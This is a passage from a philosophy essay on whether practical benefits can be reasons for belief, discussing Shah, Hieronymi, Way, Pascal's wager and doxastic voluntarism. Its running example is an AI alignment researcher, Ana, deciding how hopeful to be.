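Shah means the deliberative constraint to apply to actions as well as beliefs. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, argues that the constraint fails because of this. Suppose you are going snowshoeing and know that you will be more comfortable in wool socks. Your comfort is surely a reason to wear them. But it can move you to wear them only indirectly, by moving you to intend the necessary steps, such as opening a drawer. According to Rinard, the motivational benefit of a belief works in the same way, by leading a person to take steps towards having it. If this indirectness shows that the benefit is no reason to believe, it also shows that comfort is no reason to wear the socks.

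She makes the same objection to a related argument by Thomas Kelly, about what happens when a supposed reason disappears. If Ana found out that optimism had never helped her to work, her belief in SUCCESS would probably linger, and Kelly would conclude that she had never based the belief on that benefit. But if your feet get too hot on the walk, you keep the wool socks on until you have sat down and taken off your snowshoes, and it doesn't follow that you weren't wearing the socks for comfort.

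An evidentialist might say that comfort is a reason for an earlier bodily action, *putting on* the socks. Rinard replies that comfort leads to that action only through an intention. We could revise the constraint so that a reason must be able to produce an intention that leads directly to the action. But evidence would then fail the constraint, because on Shah's own account it moves us to believe without our first intending to. Nor does it help to say that comfort is a reason for the intention itself, because, as the toxin puzzle shows, the benefits of having an intention generally can't move us directly to have it. Rinard concludes that the constraint would rule out all practical reasons. She is a pragmatist, but she claims only to have restored the stalemate between the two sides.

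Shah has some room to reply, because his constraint concerns how premises *characteristically* move us in deliberation, and this may differ between beliefs and actions. Once you have decided on wool because it is warm, your deliberation is over, and fetching the socks merely carries out the decision. Ana's deliberation about SUCCESS isn't over when she has noted that the belief would be good for her. So perhaps a reason only has to be able to settle the question. A pragmatist could answer that Ana may decide to be a believer because of the benefit, and then need time to carry out that decision. Shah would say that she has settled only whether to make herself believe. They would then disagree about which question she had answered, and the constraint can't resolve this, because we have to know which question she is deliberating about before we can apply it.

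Two other critics suspected that the constraint excludes evidence too. A reason for which Ana believes something should help to explain why she believes it, and Anthony Booth argued in 2008 that this explanation seems to be causal. But reasons in Shah's sense are most naturally propositions, such as that a method works on larger models, and presumably a state of Ana's mind causes her belief. Yamada replies that Ana's *belief* in the result causes her to believe SUCCESS, while the result itself is her reason, because she reasons from it as a premise.

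Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen worried, also in 2008, that evidence only entitles us to believe something, and that realising we are entitled to do something seldom moves us to do it. Yamada answers with an example from *Macbeth*. People conclude that Lady Macbeth killed Duncan from the blood on her hands, not from the thought that there is evidence that she did. Transparency itself implies this, since someone deciding what to believe thinks about the blood and not about what they are entitled to believe. Both replies seem right, because the constraint, as Shah states it, allows evidence to count as a reason for belief.

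### Could natural selection explain transparency?

The second half of Shah's dilemma depends on his explanation of transparency being the best one, and Nicole Dular and Nikki Fortier have since proposed a rival. Sullivan-Bissett (2022) quotes it at length in *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*. On their account, someone deliberating about whether there is a tiger over the hill will almost always do better to follow the evidence than to consider which belief would suit them, so natural selection favoured creatures whose deliberation responds only to evidence. This would explain why we ignore other considerations when we deliberate, but it leaves open whether those considerations are reasons. Ana's benefit could still be a reason for her to believe, even if evolution has left her unable to use it in deliberation.

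The proposal avoids Shah's objections to the psychological law. It doesn't require Ana to infer anything about how her own mind works, and it gives a cause for what Shah dismissed as a brute fact about deliberation.

Sullivan-Bissett presents Dular and Fortier with a dilemma. If they mean that evolution directed *all* our belief formation at truth, they overlook many false beliefs that seem designed to be useful, such as flattering beliefs about ourselves. They had argued that a system would be too complex to evolve if it followed the evidence except when a false belief was more useful, but she thinks we probably have such a system. If they mean that evolution directed only conscious deliberation at truth, she says, their explanation is the one she published in 2018. This second objection is about originality and doesn't count against pragmatism, since Sullivan-Bissett agrees that the restricted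 explanation is consistent with pragmatism, though it doesn't entail it.

An evolutionary explanation makes transparency contingent. Wald thinks this is a mistake, because a being that could believe things without regard to their truth seems conceptually impossible. If Wald is right, evolution can't be the whole explanation of transparency, but Sullivan-Bissett finds the case for necessity weak.

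But Wald also thinks Shah's explanation fails. Suppose a friend asks what you think of an awful haircut, and you accept a norm against lying. You can still consider your friend's feelings, and you may well lie. Even if you thought the norm outweighed everything else, you could break it through weakness of will. But even in a moment of weakness, Ana can't believe SUCCESS for the sake of her working hours. A norm determines what we shouldn't do, so it seems unable to explain why we can't do something.

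Shah could reply that if Ana weighed her working hours, she wouldn't be breaking a rule of doxastic deliberation, because she would no longer be engaged in it. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why weighing them doesn't give her the belief.

Wald therefore reverses the order of explanation. He finds it plausible that practical considerations are not reasons for belief, but thinks this is *because* we can't believe on the basis of them. If we could, they would be good reasons. This still gives the evidentialist his conclusion about Ana, but it relies on the principle that something is a reason for belief only if we could believe on the basis of it. Externalists reject that principle, and Shah's explanation was supposed to make it unnecessary.

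### Reasons to have an incorrect belief

Yamada grants Shah's explanation but denies that evidentialism follows. The explanation is about when a belief is correct, so to reach a conclusion about reasons, Shah has to add that something is a reason for a belief only if it indicates that the belief would be correct. Since a belief is correct if and only if it is true, this amounts to saying that only evidence can be a reason for belief, which is what Shah set out to prove. A pragmatist can accept this standard of correctness and still say that there are sometimes reasons to have an incorrect belief, just as there may be reasons to do something immoral.

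Yamada looks for a connection that both sides could accept. We might say that a reason for a belief is anything that indicates that having the belief would be good in some way, but then the fact that believing something would save mankind would be a reason to believe it. Shah could exclude such cases by adding that only true beliefs can be desirable in any way, but he accepts that false beliefs can be desirable too.

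This objection seems to me the hardest for Shah to meet.

It doesn't depend on any doubtful example, and the Boy Scout's half hitch already suggested that a standard of correctness need not determine what there is reason to do. Shah can insist that belief is special because we can't deliberate about it without applying its standard. But a pragmatist can agree that Ana must apply the standard whenever she deliberates, and still ask why nothing outside her deliberation could count in favour of the belief.

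### What Ana takes to be evidence

Worsnip (2021), in *From Impossibility to Evidentialism?*, questions whether our inability to believe for practical reasons could support evidentialism at all. People often base beliefs on bad evidence, and can even consciously base them on a horoscope, which is no evidence at all. At most, we can't base a belief on something that *we ourselves take* to be irrelevant to its truth. Evidentialism says that only genuine evidence can be a reason for belief, so what it excludes differs from what we are unable to base beliefs on.

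Shah discusses a man who thinks that whatever is good for him is probably true, and who could therefore reason from the benefits of a belief to the belief itself. Shah says the man has accepted an unwarranted principle about evidence, and so is still trying to weigh evidence. That is a fair description of the man, but it raises a problem for the argument about Ana. If she came to think that the world rewards people who need to be hopeful, she could use the motivational benefit as a premise and conclude that people will achieve alignment. Since her present, more sensible opinion could change, it is no longer clear that the deliberative constraint excludes the benefit.

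The obvious repair is to require that a reason could move her through *good* reasoning. Jonathan Way has defended such a condition, and it rules out both the horoscope and the rewarding world. But it rules them out because the reasoning would be bad, so the argument no longer relies on our inability to believe for practical reasons. Ho and Rinard both reject Way's version too. Rinard objects that no reasoning, good or bad, takes a person directly from the comfort of wool socks to wearing them.

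### What follows about Ana

If transparency holds whenever Ana is making up her mind, she can't reason from the motivational benefit to a belief in SUCCESS. Even if she reminds herself that she works better when she is hopeful, she will still have to ask whether people are going to succeed, and her evidence suggests that they probably won't. (Shah discusses only belief, so whether she could raise her credence for the sake of the benefit is a further question.) Foley could accept all of this, as could any pragmatist who thinks that people are unable to act on some of their reasons.

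Suppose that Ana's work would save many lives and that she will give it up unless she believes SUCCESS. Shah's whole argument is needed to show that this benefit is *no reason* for her to believe it. A pragmatist can say that she has a very strong reason to believe SUCCESS but is unfortunately unable to respond to it. To deny that she has this reason, Shah needs either the principle that reasons must be able to guide us or the claim that reasons for belief must indicate correctness. A pragmatist has grounds for rejecting the principle, and the claim assumes evidentialism.

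Even if Shah's whole argument succeeds, Ana is still free to try to acquire the belief by other means, as Pascal advised people to do with belief in God. If the question were what belief to bring about, Shah says, "the pragmatist would win hands down".

Piller reaches Shah's conclusion without relying on transparency. In his view, to believe something is to have answered the question whether it is true, and only considerations relevant to a question are relevant to answering it. When he wonders whether he has locked the door of a friend's house, the pleasure he would take in believing that he has is obviously irrelevant. He admits that critics may find this trivial, because answering a question in the required sense may be nothing more than believing. If so, the premise about answering questions just restates the conclusion about belief, and a pragmatist has no reason to accept it. To avoid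 this, an evidentialist has to say more about what it is to settle a question and why the benefits of an answer can't help to settle it.

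## Hieronymi's account: constitutive and extrinsic reasons

Hieronymi (2005) offers such an account in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*. She thinks philosophers have trouble with wrong-kind reasons because they start from a poor definition of a reason. Her own definition is meant to solve the problem for belief, intention and many other attitudes. She starts from what it is to have a belief, whereas Shah started from what happens when people deliberate.

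### Two ways to count in favour of a belief

Many philosophers define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or an attitude. Suppose you are wondering whether the butler is guilty. He wanted revenge, which is some evidence that he is. A mob has also threatened to kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you lie too badly to do this unless you believe he is guilty. His motive and the mob's threat both count in favour of believing him guilty, so by this definition both are reasons to believe it.

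Hieronymi agrees that the threat is a reason to *want* to believe it, or to try to, but the usual definition of a reason gives us no grounds for denying that the threat is also a reason for the belief. If supposing something would advance an argument, that is a reason to suppose it. The definition doesn't explain why the fact that believing something would advance your career isn't likewise a reason to believe it.

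Saying that the threat can't justify the belief doesn't help either. If whatever counts in favour of a belief is a reason for it, then someone who, to save his own life, believes that the butler is guilty has a good reason, and is in that sense justified. We want to call this the wrong kind of justification, but then we have to explain what is wrong with it.

Intentions raise the same difficulty. A government might be convinced that it would be good to intend to retaliate, because the intention would deter an attack, and still not think that it should retaliate.

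### From reasons to questions

Hieronymi starts from the idea that a reason is an item in a piece of reasoning, and that reasoning is directed at a question. No fact is a reason by itself. The fact that her office is on the third floor could be a reason to take the lift, the reason her students don't come to see her, or a reason for her to feel guilty. She defines a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. The butler's motive bears on whether he did it, and the mob's threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did.

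Separating these questions isn't enough to identify the wrong kind of reason, because the answer to one can bear on the other. It is often good to have true beliefs, so evidence that the butler is guilty may also show that it would be good to believe he is. Occasionally, the usefulness of a belief is evidence that it is true. Hieronymi therefore asks which attitude a person has once she settles each question.

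If you conclude from the evidence that the butler did it, you thereby believe that he did it. If you are instead convinced that believing him guilty would save your life, you have concluded that this would be a *good* belief to have. You may then want to believe he did it, or look for a way to make yourself believe it, but you can still have no idea who did it.

A *constitutive* reason for an attitude is one that bears, or that the person takes to bear, on a question whose settling amounts to having the attitude. An *extrinsic* reason shows that the attitude would be good to have but doesn't bear on that question. Hieronymi identifies the right kind of reasons with constitutive reasons and the wrong kind with extrinsic ones. The mob's threat is an extrinsic reason for believing the butler guilty, because it doesn't bear on whether he is guilty. It is also a constitutive reason for a different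 belief, that it would be good to believe him guilty.

Ana's case has the same structure. When she is convinced that she works better if she believes SUCCESS, she has settled whether the belief would be good for her. Her credence in that may be 0.95, but her credence in SUCCESS is still 0.20.

### Is settling a question anything more than believing?

Piller's critics could say that answering a question, in the sense he needs, is just believing. Hieronymi (2010), in *Research Overview*, accepts this about her own account. She would say that to settle positively the question of whether something is so is to believe that it is. She admits that this makes her claim "seemingly empty", so she has to explain why it is worth making.

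Hieronymi explains this by arguing, in *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), that to believe something is to take it to be true in a way that leaves you answerable for it. People can ask you what shows that it is true and how it fits with your other beliefs, which they can't ask of someone who is only supposing it for the sake of argument. If you ask someone why she thinks the butler is guilty, you want a case for his guilt, and an account of how she came to believe it is no substitute, whereas if you ask why she has a headache, you want to know what caused it.

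This gives Hieronymi an advantage over Shah, whose argument is about deliberation. Suppose Ana gradually comes to believe SUCCESS over a few cheerful months without deliberating about it. A colleague can still ask why she thinks people are going to succeed. "Because I work better when I think so" might accurately explain how she came to believe it, but it gives the colleague no evidence that they will. So the benefit is an extrinsic reason for Ana's belief, however she came to have it.

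### Six considerations about alignment

Some considerations about alignment are easier than others to classify as constitutive or extrinsic reasons. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published work on using automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research) to mitigate alignment failures. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, after internal tests. The table classifies these two developments and four hypothetical facts about Ana.

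| Consideration | Question it bears on | Kind of reason for or against believing SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers can mitigate some alignment failures (if they can) | Will people achieve alignment in time? | Constitutive, for |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests | Will people achieve alignment in time? | Constitutive, mainly against |
| Ana's horoscope promises a breakthrough, and she trusts horoscopes | Will people achieve alignment in time? (or so Ana thinks) | Constitutive, for, but bad |
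| Ana works better when she believes SUCCESS | Would the belief be good to have? | Extrinsic, for |
| Ana would be careless about other precautions if she believed SUCCESS | Would the belief be good to have? | Extrinsic, against |
| Ana's team has funding for the next five years | Both | Constitutive and extrinsic, for |

People can agree that a consideration is constitutive but disagree about what it shows. The news about Astra suggests that even a leading company can't yet make its newest models behave as it wants. But the company found the problem before release and held the model back, which is mildly encouraging. Someone may also doubt that automated researchers could cope with systems much more capable than themselves. These disagreements are about whether people will achieve alignment, and Ana's working hours don't bear on that.

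The funding gives Ana two reasons. It makes SUCCESS slightly more likely, because her team will have time to finish its experiments. It also makes the belief more useful to her, because she now has five years of work ahead and will do it better if she is hopeful. In a similar case from Hieronymi, it is Friday and she has an exam next Wednesday. She has plenty of time to study, which makes it likely that she will do well. She also wants to enjoy the weekend, and she will if she believes she will do well.

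Constitutive reasons can be bad ones, which is why the table includes the horoscope. In *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, Hieronymi (2013) gives the example of believing that things will go well today because she is a Capricorn. Her star sign is a bad reason, but it is of the right kind if she takes it to bear on how the day will go. That the belief would make her feel better is a reason of the wrong kind, but a pretty good one, much as feeling better is a good reason to take an aspirin.

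In her 2005 paper, Hieronymi lists several mistakes a person can make with constitutive reasons. Ana could be wrong about the facts, as she would be if the reports about Astra were false. She could be wrong about whether something bears on the question, as she is about the horoscope. Or she could treat a consideration as settling the question when it is only relevant, such as by concluding from one good result with automated researchers that the problem is practically solved.

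Counting the horoscope as a reason of the right kind creates a difficulty for Hieronymi's account. Right-kind reasons are supposed to contribute to the rationality of an attitude, and Heuer points out that the horoscope can do this only if a person could rationally believe that the stars influence our lives. If nobody could, then Hieronymi's right-kind reasons don't always contribute to an attitude's rationality.

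But the same feature helps with a problem Shah had. If Ana came to think that the world rewards people who need to be hopeful, Hieronymi could say that the benefit had become a constitutive, though very bad, reason for her to believe SUCCESS. So calling the benefit extrinsic assumes Ana is sensible enough not to treat it as evidence.

### Attitudes for which usefulness is an ordinary reason

Hieronymi calls an attitude *commitment-constituted* if having it commits a person to an answer to some question. Belief and intention are her clearest examples. If you believe that it will rain, you are answerable for your view that it will, and if you intend to go to Paris, you are answerable for your decision to go. There can be extrinsic reasons for or against any such attitude, because people can always think about their own attitudes and notice that one would be useful or embarrassing.

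Hieronymi describes supposing, imagining and remembering as action-like, unlike belief. Once you are convinced that it would be good to imagine something, you decide to do so, and you can fail to carry out that decision like any other. If someone asks you to imagine that there is no heaven, the request is a good reason to imagine it, while evidence about heaven is a reason for belief. Likewise, needing to get to the shop is a good reason to remember where you put your keys.

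Sharadin makes the same observation using the example of a mad billionaire who offers you a million dollars to imagine that the Democrats will keep control of the Senate. The money is an ordinary reason to imagine this.

Hieronymi also thinks that there are no wrong-kind reasons for ordinary actions, because anything that counts in favour of an action bears on whether to do it. When you settle whether to act, you form an intention, which you still have to carry out. So she could answer Rinard's objection about the wool socks much as Shah could. Your comfort is a constitutive reason for intending to wear them, and opening the drawer only carries out that intention.

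### Admiration and fear

Sharadin objects that Hieronymi's account leaves out attitudes that clearly have wrong-kind reasons. Lara's generosity is the right kind of reason to admire her, and her benefactor's offer to pay you for admiring her is the wrong kind. But settling a question never amounts to admiring Lara. If you settled whether she is generous, brave and deserving of admiration, you would have beliefs about her, but admiration also involves feeling. If admiration has no such question, Lara's generosity can't bear on it, so Hieronymi's account can't count her generosity as a right-kind reason. Fear is an even clearer example, because someone can be certain that a spider is harmless and still be terrified of it.

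Hieronymi had anticipated doubts of this kind. Because we can ask people for their reasons for admiring someone, Hieronymi thinks admiration must be either action-like or commitment-constituted. It can't be action-like, because action-like attitudes have no wrong-kind reasons and admiration does. Admiration must therefore commit us to answers to some questions, though it may take careful work to find out which. She had already suggested that for resentment the questions might concern whether the wrong was genuine, the standing of the wrongdoer, one's own standing and whether the wrong still matters. On this view, we forgive someone by changing our answer about whether the wrong still matters, and we can't do that merely because resentment is bad for us.

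This argument works only if there is no third possibility, and Sharadin suggests one. He compares a map of the London Underground with a paint splatter that happens to look like it. We can ask whether either is beautiful or cost too much to make, but only the map has to be accurate to be good of its kind. Similarly, he says, belief is by its nature subject to a standard of truth and admiration to a standard of admirability, while imagination has no such standard. On this view, a right-kind reason for an attitude is evidence that the attitude meets its own standard. This covers admiration and fear without identifying them with answers to questions, and it explains why the billionaire's money is an ordinary reason to imagine something.

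Sharadin's account seems to fit the emotions better. It classifies Ana's case as Hieronymi's does, because the motivational benefit is not evidence that SUCCESS is true. But Sharadin insists that wrong-kind reasons are still reasons. If he is right, we can draw the distinction without siding with the evidentialist.

### Heuer on the reasons for intentions

Hieronymi's account implies that belief and intention work in the same way. The right kind of reasons for intending to do something are those that bear on whether to do it. Heuer denies this. She imagines Julie, a talented young writer who has most reason to write a novel. Intending to write a novel would daunt Julie so much that she would give up, but if she sets out to write a short story, it may grow into a novel. She therefore has reason to intend to write a short story, even though she has most reason to write a novel.

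Heuer calls this a facilitative reason: a reason to have an intention because having it will help you to do what you have reason to do. It depends on the value of having the intention, so many accounts would classify it as the wrong kind of reason. Heuer thinks it is the most common reason for intending anything. If so, intention differs sharply from belief. Ana might sensibly take up a small project because a large one would discourage her, but she can't sensibly believe SUCCESS because a credence of 0.20 discourages her.

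Hieronymi could reply that Julie's fear of long projects seems to be a good reason to *begin* a short story, and so it does bear on what to do. Hieronymi says something similar about a laboratory testing an intention detector. If the researcher asks you to intend to drink a glass of water, you can simply drink it, because you know that deciding to drink it will produce the intention.

Heuer accepts that we can often acquire an intention by acting in this way. She sees this as another difference from belief, because it is not irrational to acquire an intention for its benefits when the intention leads to an action, whereas it would be irrational to acquire a belief for such a reason. She concludes that philosophers should stop talking about right and wrong kinds of reasons except in the theory of value. She still finds the contrast between evidence and benefits relatively clear for belief,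 so her criticism threatens Hieronymi's claim to have a general theory but does not change how Ana's reasons are classified.

### Hieronymi's reply to Schroeder

Schroeder had argued that some reasons with all the marks of the right kind don't bear on the relevant question. His most difficult case for Hieronymi adds a spouse to the example about driving to Los Angeles. His brother will ring this afternoon, but his spouse needs a decision now to plan who will have the car. This seems a perfectly good reason to make up his mind, but it doesn't bear on whether to drive, because the spouse doesn't mind which way he decides.

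Hieronymi first objects to the method. We may begin an inquiry by calling anything that quacks a duck, but once we know what ducks are, we can deny that a quacking robot at Disneyland is one. Similarly, a good account of the right kind of reason can reclassify some of the cases we started with. This is fair, but it means we must rely more on the account itself, and Sharadin's objection suggests that the account may be too narrow.

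She also explains the case by distinguishing deciding whether to drive from *getting the decision made*. The spouse's need is a reason only for the latter. People can do one without the other, for example by resolving to decide by bedtime and then lying awake undecided.

However, if he decides now to stay at home, he expects the call to give him reason to change his mind. Hieronymi replies that the spouse will now be relying on his decision, which gives him a new reason to stick to it. The considerations that were insufficient before the request are therefore sufficient afterwards.

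Hieronymi's distinction has a parallel in Ana's work. If a funder needs her forecast by Friday, she has a reason to settle the question about SUCCESS, or at least to reach a number. The deadline doesn't favour one answer over another, whereas the motivational benefit does. But Hieronymi omits Schroeder's examples about belief for simplicity, so it is less clear what she would say about the spot on his skin. She might say that he has no belief yet because he finds the evidence insufficient. We would then want to know why the same evidence could be sufficient if no laboratory report were on its way.

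### Are extrinsic reasons reasons to believe?

The distinction shows only that the motivational benefit and the evidence bear on different questions. To support evidentialism, it would also have to show that the benefit is no reason for Ana's belief at all.

Hieronymi seems to prefer not to call an extrinsic reason a reason for believing. In 2005 she says that extrinsic reasons are not "really" reasons for believing, because you can be convinced by them and still not have the belief. In her 2013 paper she compares a belief with a window. If a room is stuffy, you have a reason to bring it about that the window is open, and we call this a reason to open the window. If believing something would improve your mood, you may also have a reason to bring it about that you believe it. But Hieronymi thinks it is confusing to call this a reason "to believe" it, because believing, unlike being open, is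 something we do by settling a question.

A pragmatist could accept every line of the table and still use the phrase for both kinds of reason. She might say that Ana has constitutive reasons to doubt SUCCESS and an extrinsic reason to believe it. Hieronymi objected that the usual definition doesn't distinguish the two kinds, but a definition of reasons in general doesn't have to. We could keep defining a reason as whatever counts in favour of an attitude, and use Hieronymi's questions to divide reasons into kinds.

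To rule this out, Hieronymi would need to show that something is a reason for an attitude only if being convinced by it could amount to having the attitude. This is close to Shah's deliberative constraint, and anyone who rejects that constraint is likely to reject this too. In support, Hieronymi suggests that the reasons that justify an activity in the ordinary sense are those that, in convincing us, bring us to engage in it. Extrinsic reasons justify a belief only in the way that they might justify falling asleep or falling in love, by justifying whatever we do to bring it about. But she says she doesn't have a complete answer to why constitutive reasons should be the right kind.

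Evidentialists and pragmatists can therefore both accept her distinction. It doesn't settle their disagreement about whether an answer about alignment and an answer about the belief's benefits ever combine into a single verdict about what Ana ought to believe.

### Which question does a credence of 0.20 settle?

Hieronymi writes about outright belief, but Ana's evidence supports only a credence of 0.20. That credence doesn't settle whether people will achieve alignment, because Ana allows that they might.

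Perhaps it settles how likely they are to succeed, but "likely" here must mean likely *given the evidence*. In the earlier example about the size of the field, Ana's credence in SUCCESS is 0.20, although she is sure that the real chance is either 0.15 or 0.25. If the question were about the real chance, she would have to say that 0.20 is wrong. But 0.20 is a sensible answer if the question is how likely SUCCESS is given her evidence.

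This still seems to require too much of some people. A child with no opinion about what her evidence supports can be more confident that her father will come home than that it will snow. So a credence may not be the same thing as an outright belief about probabilities.

The answerability part of Hieronymi's account applies more easily to credences. A colleague can ask Ana why her credence is 0.20 and not 0.05, and she has to cite results, deadlines and earlier failures. If she also gives a credence of 0.90 to failure, he can object that the two add up to more than 1. "I work better at 0.40" would not answer either challenge. A credence therefore seems to be commitment-constituted, even if having one doesn't settle a question with a yes or a no. So the motivational benefit is an extrinsic reason for raising it.

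Transparency also seems to carry over. When Ana asks how confident to be in SUCCESS, she finds herself asking how likely SUCCESS is, given what she knows. She can't raise her confidence from 0.20 to 0.40 just by reflecting that she would be more cheerful at 0.40.

Shah's explanation of transparency needs some revision, however, because a credence of 0.20 is neither true nor false and so can't meet his standard of correctness. A natural replacement is accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions, measures this with a penalty. If Ana's credence in SUCCESS is *c*, her penalty is (1 − *c*)² if people succeed and *c*² if they fail. Since her evidence makes success 0.20 likely, the penalty she should expect is

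0.20 × (1 − *c*)² + 0.80 × *c*².

This is 0.16 if *c* is 0.20 and 0.20 if *c* is 0.40, and no value of *c* gives less than 0.16. So she would expect to become less accurate by becoming more hopeful. We could add a bonus for the extra hours she would work, and a large enough one would favour a higher credence. But we would then be measuring how good the credence is to have, as well as how close to the truth she can expect it to be.

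Evidence about alignment is also rarely exact enough to support a single credence. Ana's might support anything from 0.15 to 0.30, so she could settle on 0.30 without ignoring it. A pragmatist could suggest that she may legitimately choose within that range on the basis of the benefit. On Hieronymi's account, the benefit would still be an extrinsic reason, since it has no bearing on how likely SUCCESS is. Ana could just as well leave her credence vague. Even at 0.30, she would think failure more than twice as likely as success.

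## Reasons to bring it about that one believes

An evidentialist can say that the motivational benefit gives Ana a reason to *want* to believe SUCCESS, or to cause herself to believe it, but not a reason to believe it. Derek Parfit and John Skorupski both treat the benefits of attitudes this way, and Thomas Kelly argued in 2002 that such benefits can't make a belief rational. Pragmatists answer that the benefit can also be a reason for the belief itself.

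The redirection needs support because, as Hieronymi pointed out in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, the usual definition of a reason allows the benefit to be a reason for the belief too. Ingmar Persson defends the redirection by arguing that a reason is a reason for whatever response it directly justifies as the outcome of reasoning. On this view, the benefit justifies Ana in wanting the belief but not in having it. A pragmatist who rejects Shah's deliberative constraint is unlikely to agree.

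### How reasons pass from ends to means

Jonathan Way offers a different argument in *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason* (2012). He starts from the fact that we often have a reason for one thing because we have a reason for another. If Ana has a reason to attend a workshop in another city, for example, she has a reason to buy a train ticket. Way observes that wrong-kind reasons for an attitude transmit very differently from other reasons. He thinks the best explanation is that they are reasons to want the attitude and bring it about, rather than reasons for the attitude itself.

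Suppose that joining a cheerful research group would help Ana to believe SUCCESS. The motivational benefit of believing it is then a reason for her to join. If a new experiment supports SUCCESS, the result is a reason to believe SUCCESS, but it isn't a reason to join the group in order to believe it.

Evidence also transmits from a proposition to what follows from it. If people are going to achieve alignment in time, no AI system will wipe out humanity next year. So if Ana had enough evidence to believe SUCCESS, she would also have enough to believe that humanity will survive next year's AI systems. The benefit of believing SUCCESS doesn't transmit in this way, because believing that next year is safe might not make her work longer hours, and might even make her work less.

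Both differences make sense if the benefit is a reason to bring about the belief. Bringing about a belief is something Ana does, and a reason to do something is usually also a reason to take the means to it. But a reason to cause one belief need not be a reason to cause every belief that follows from it.

A pragmatist could reply that there are two kinds of reasons for belief and that it's no surprise if they transmit differently. But everyone agrees that Ana has a reason to bring about the belief, and this is enough to explain why she has a reason to join the group. The pragmatist's extra reason for belief doesn't seem to explain anything more, so the redirection is the simpler view. A pragmatist may still have other grounds for the extra reason.

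Philosophers also disagree about which means to an end we have reason to take. If a reason to pursue an end always gives us some reason to take any means to it, Ana has a reason to lock up her most pessimistic colleague. One can accept this and say that her reasons against doing so are vastly stronger, but some people will find it more natural to say that she has no such reason.

### Pascal's wager

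Pascal's argument for believing in God is the classic case of a reason to bring about a belief. Suppose God rewards believers with infinite happiness and punishes unbelievers for ever. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *f* is the finite value of being a believer if he doesn't, the expected value of believing is

*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

This is infinite for any nonzero *p*. Not believing can't do as well, so Pascal concludes that believing is in our interest.

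Ana could make a similar calculation with finite numbers. If the belief raises the chance that she stays in the field from *n* to *b*, and her staying is worth *V*, then the belief is worth (*b* − *n*) × *V*, minus any harm it does. This calculation doesn't make SUCCESS more likely, just as Pascal's doesn't increase *p*.

Pascal blamed the passions of anyone who accepted his argument but still couldn't believe in God, since "reason impels you to believe and yet you cannot do so". Shah disagrees. He imagines Bob, who finds the argument convincing and concludes that it would be good for him to believe that God exists. But Bob can't infer from this that God does exist. His reasoning has gone as far as it can, and his passions aren't obstructing it.

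Pascal's practical advice was to behave as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came naturally. Shah describes several ways this might work. The simplest is conditioning. If Bob's new community rewards pious behaviour and disapproves of doubt, he may eventually find that he believes. Ana could be conditioned in the same way by a team that praises confident colleagues and goes quiet whenever someone mentions failure. The praise would cause her belief, but she couldn't use it as a premise, because she knows it is no evidence about alignment.

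Religious practice might also put Bob in a position to learn something, a possibility Shah takes from William James. James compared the sceptic to a man who demands proof of everything his companions tell him and so never gets to know them. If God reveals himself only to trusting people, Bob may have to become trusting before he can find out that God exists. If Bob then has an experience of God, his reason for believing is that experience and not the wager. (If God causes the belief without any experience, Bob doesn't believe for a reason, just as he wouldn't if a pill had caused it.) Similarly, Ana might join an optimistic laboratory to improve her mood and discover that it has impressive unpublished results. Her reason for believing SUCCESS would then be those results and not the benefit she joined for.

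Finally, the community might change how Bob weighs the evidence, so that considerations he once saw as weak, or as no evidence at all, come to seem strong. This would probably happen to Ana. After a year among optimists, she might find the same experiments on small models more persuasive. She would believe SUCCESS on what she took to be good evidence, and she would struggle to tell whether she had learned to read the experiments better or only picked up her colleagues' habits.

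In all these cases, the benefit is a reason for an action, such as going to Mass or changing jobs, so an evidentialist can accept Pascal's advice.

### Could Ana knowingly believe at will?

The slow methods would be unnecessary if Ana could believe SUCCESS just by deciding to. Philosophers usually distinguish direct from indirect control over belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* points out that you can't choose to be able to play a musical instrument, but you can choose to learn one. Most people accept that we have some indirect control over our beliefs, but direct control is more controversial.

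In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that we necessarily lack direct control over our beliefs, because belief aims at truth. Our inability to blush at will is different, since we can easily imagine people who could. If Ana could acquire beliefs at will, she could acquire them whether or not they were true. But she couldn't regard something as her belief, and so as something she takes to be true, while knowing that she had acquired it regardless of its truth. So whenever she succeeded in willing a belief, she would have to think that she hadn't willed it. Williams doubted that anyone could know she had an ability if she always had to deny having used it.

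Jonathan Bennett answered Williams in 1990 by imagining a community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it. A Credamite then forgets how the belief arose. If someone tells him, he either rejects the story or loses the belief. He knows that he sometimes wills himself to believe things, perhaps because others have told him about past cases, but he never knows this of a belief he still has. Hieronymi thinks this is a successful counterexample to the argument as Williams stated it, and it seems to be one.

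Even a Credamite would have trouble with Ana's belief, however. Bennett allows his people to will a belief only if they already see some evidence for it and could sanely have accepted it. Ana's evidence makes failure four times as likely as success. The trick also fails if forgetting would require drastic changes to a person's other beliefs. Ana has presumably given her estimate of 0.20 to colleagues and built plans around it, so she would have to forget a lot.

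In *Believing intentionally*, Matthias Steup (2017) defends a kind of direct control over belief. He describes people who weigh reasons for and against believing something, decide which attitude to take, and have that attitude because they decided to. If he is right, the will has more influence on belief than Williams supposed. But such decisions are probably easiest when the evidence is fairly balanced, and Ana's isn't. She would also have to decide on the basis of the benefit alone, which is harder to imagine than deciding after weighing evidence on both sides.

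### Settling a question and managing one's mind

Hieronymi thinks that Williams's conclusion is true even though his argument fails. She distinguishes *evaluative* from *managerial* control over beliefs. We exercise evaluative control when we reconsider a question and our belief changes as we do so. For example, you might think it takes forty-five minutes to drive to the airport, then learn that you have to leave at rush hour and reconsider how long the drive will take. Managerial control is the kind we have over cars and coffee cups, which we move about to suit our purposes. We can also manage our own beliefs, by doing something that will produce them.

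The motivational benefit is an extrinsic reason, so Ana can't use it to exercise evaluative control over her belief in SUCCESS. She can only decide to act on her own mind to bring the belief about.

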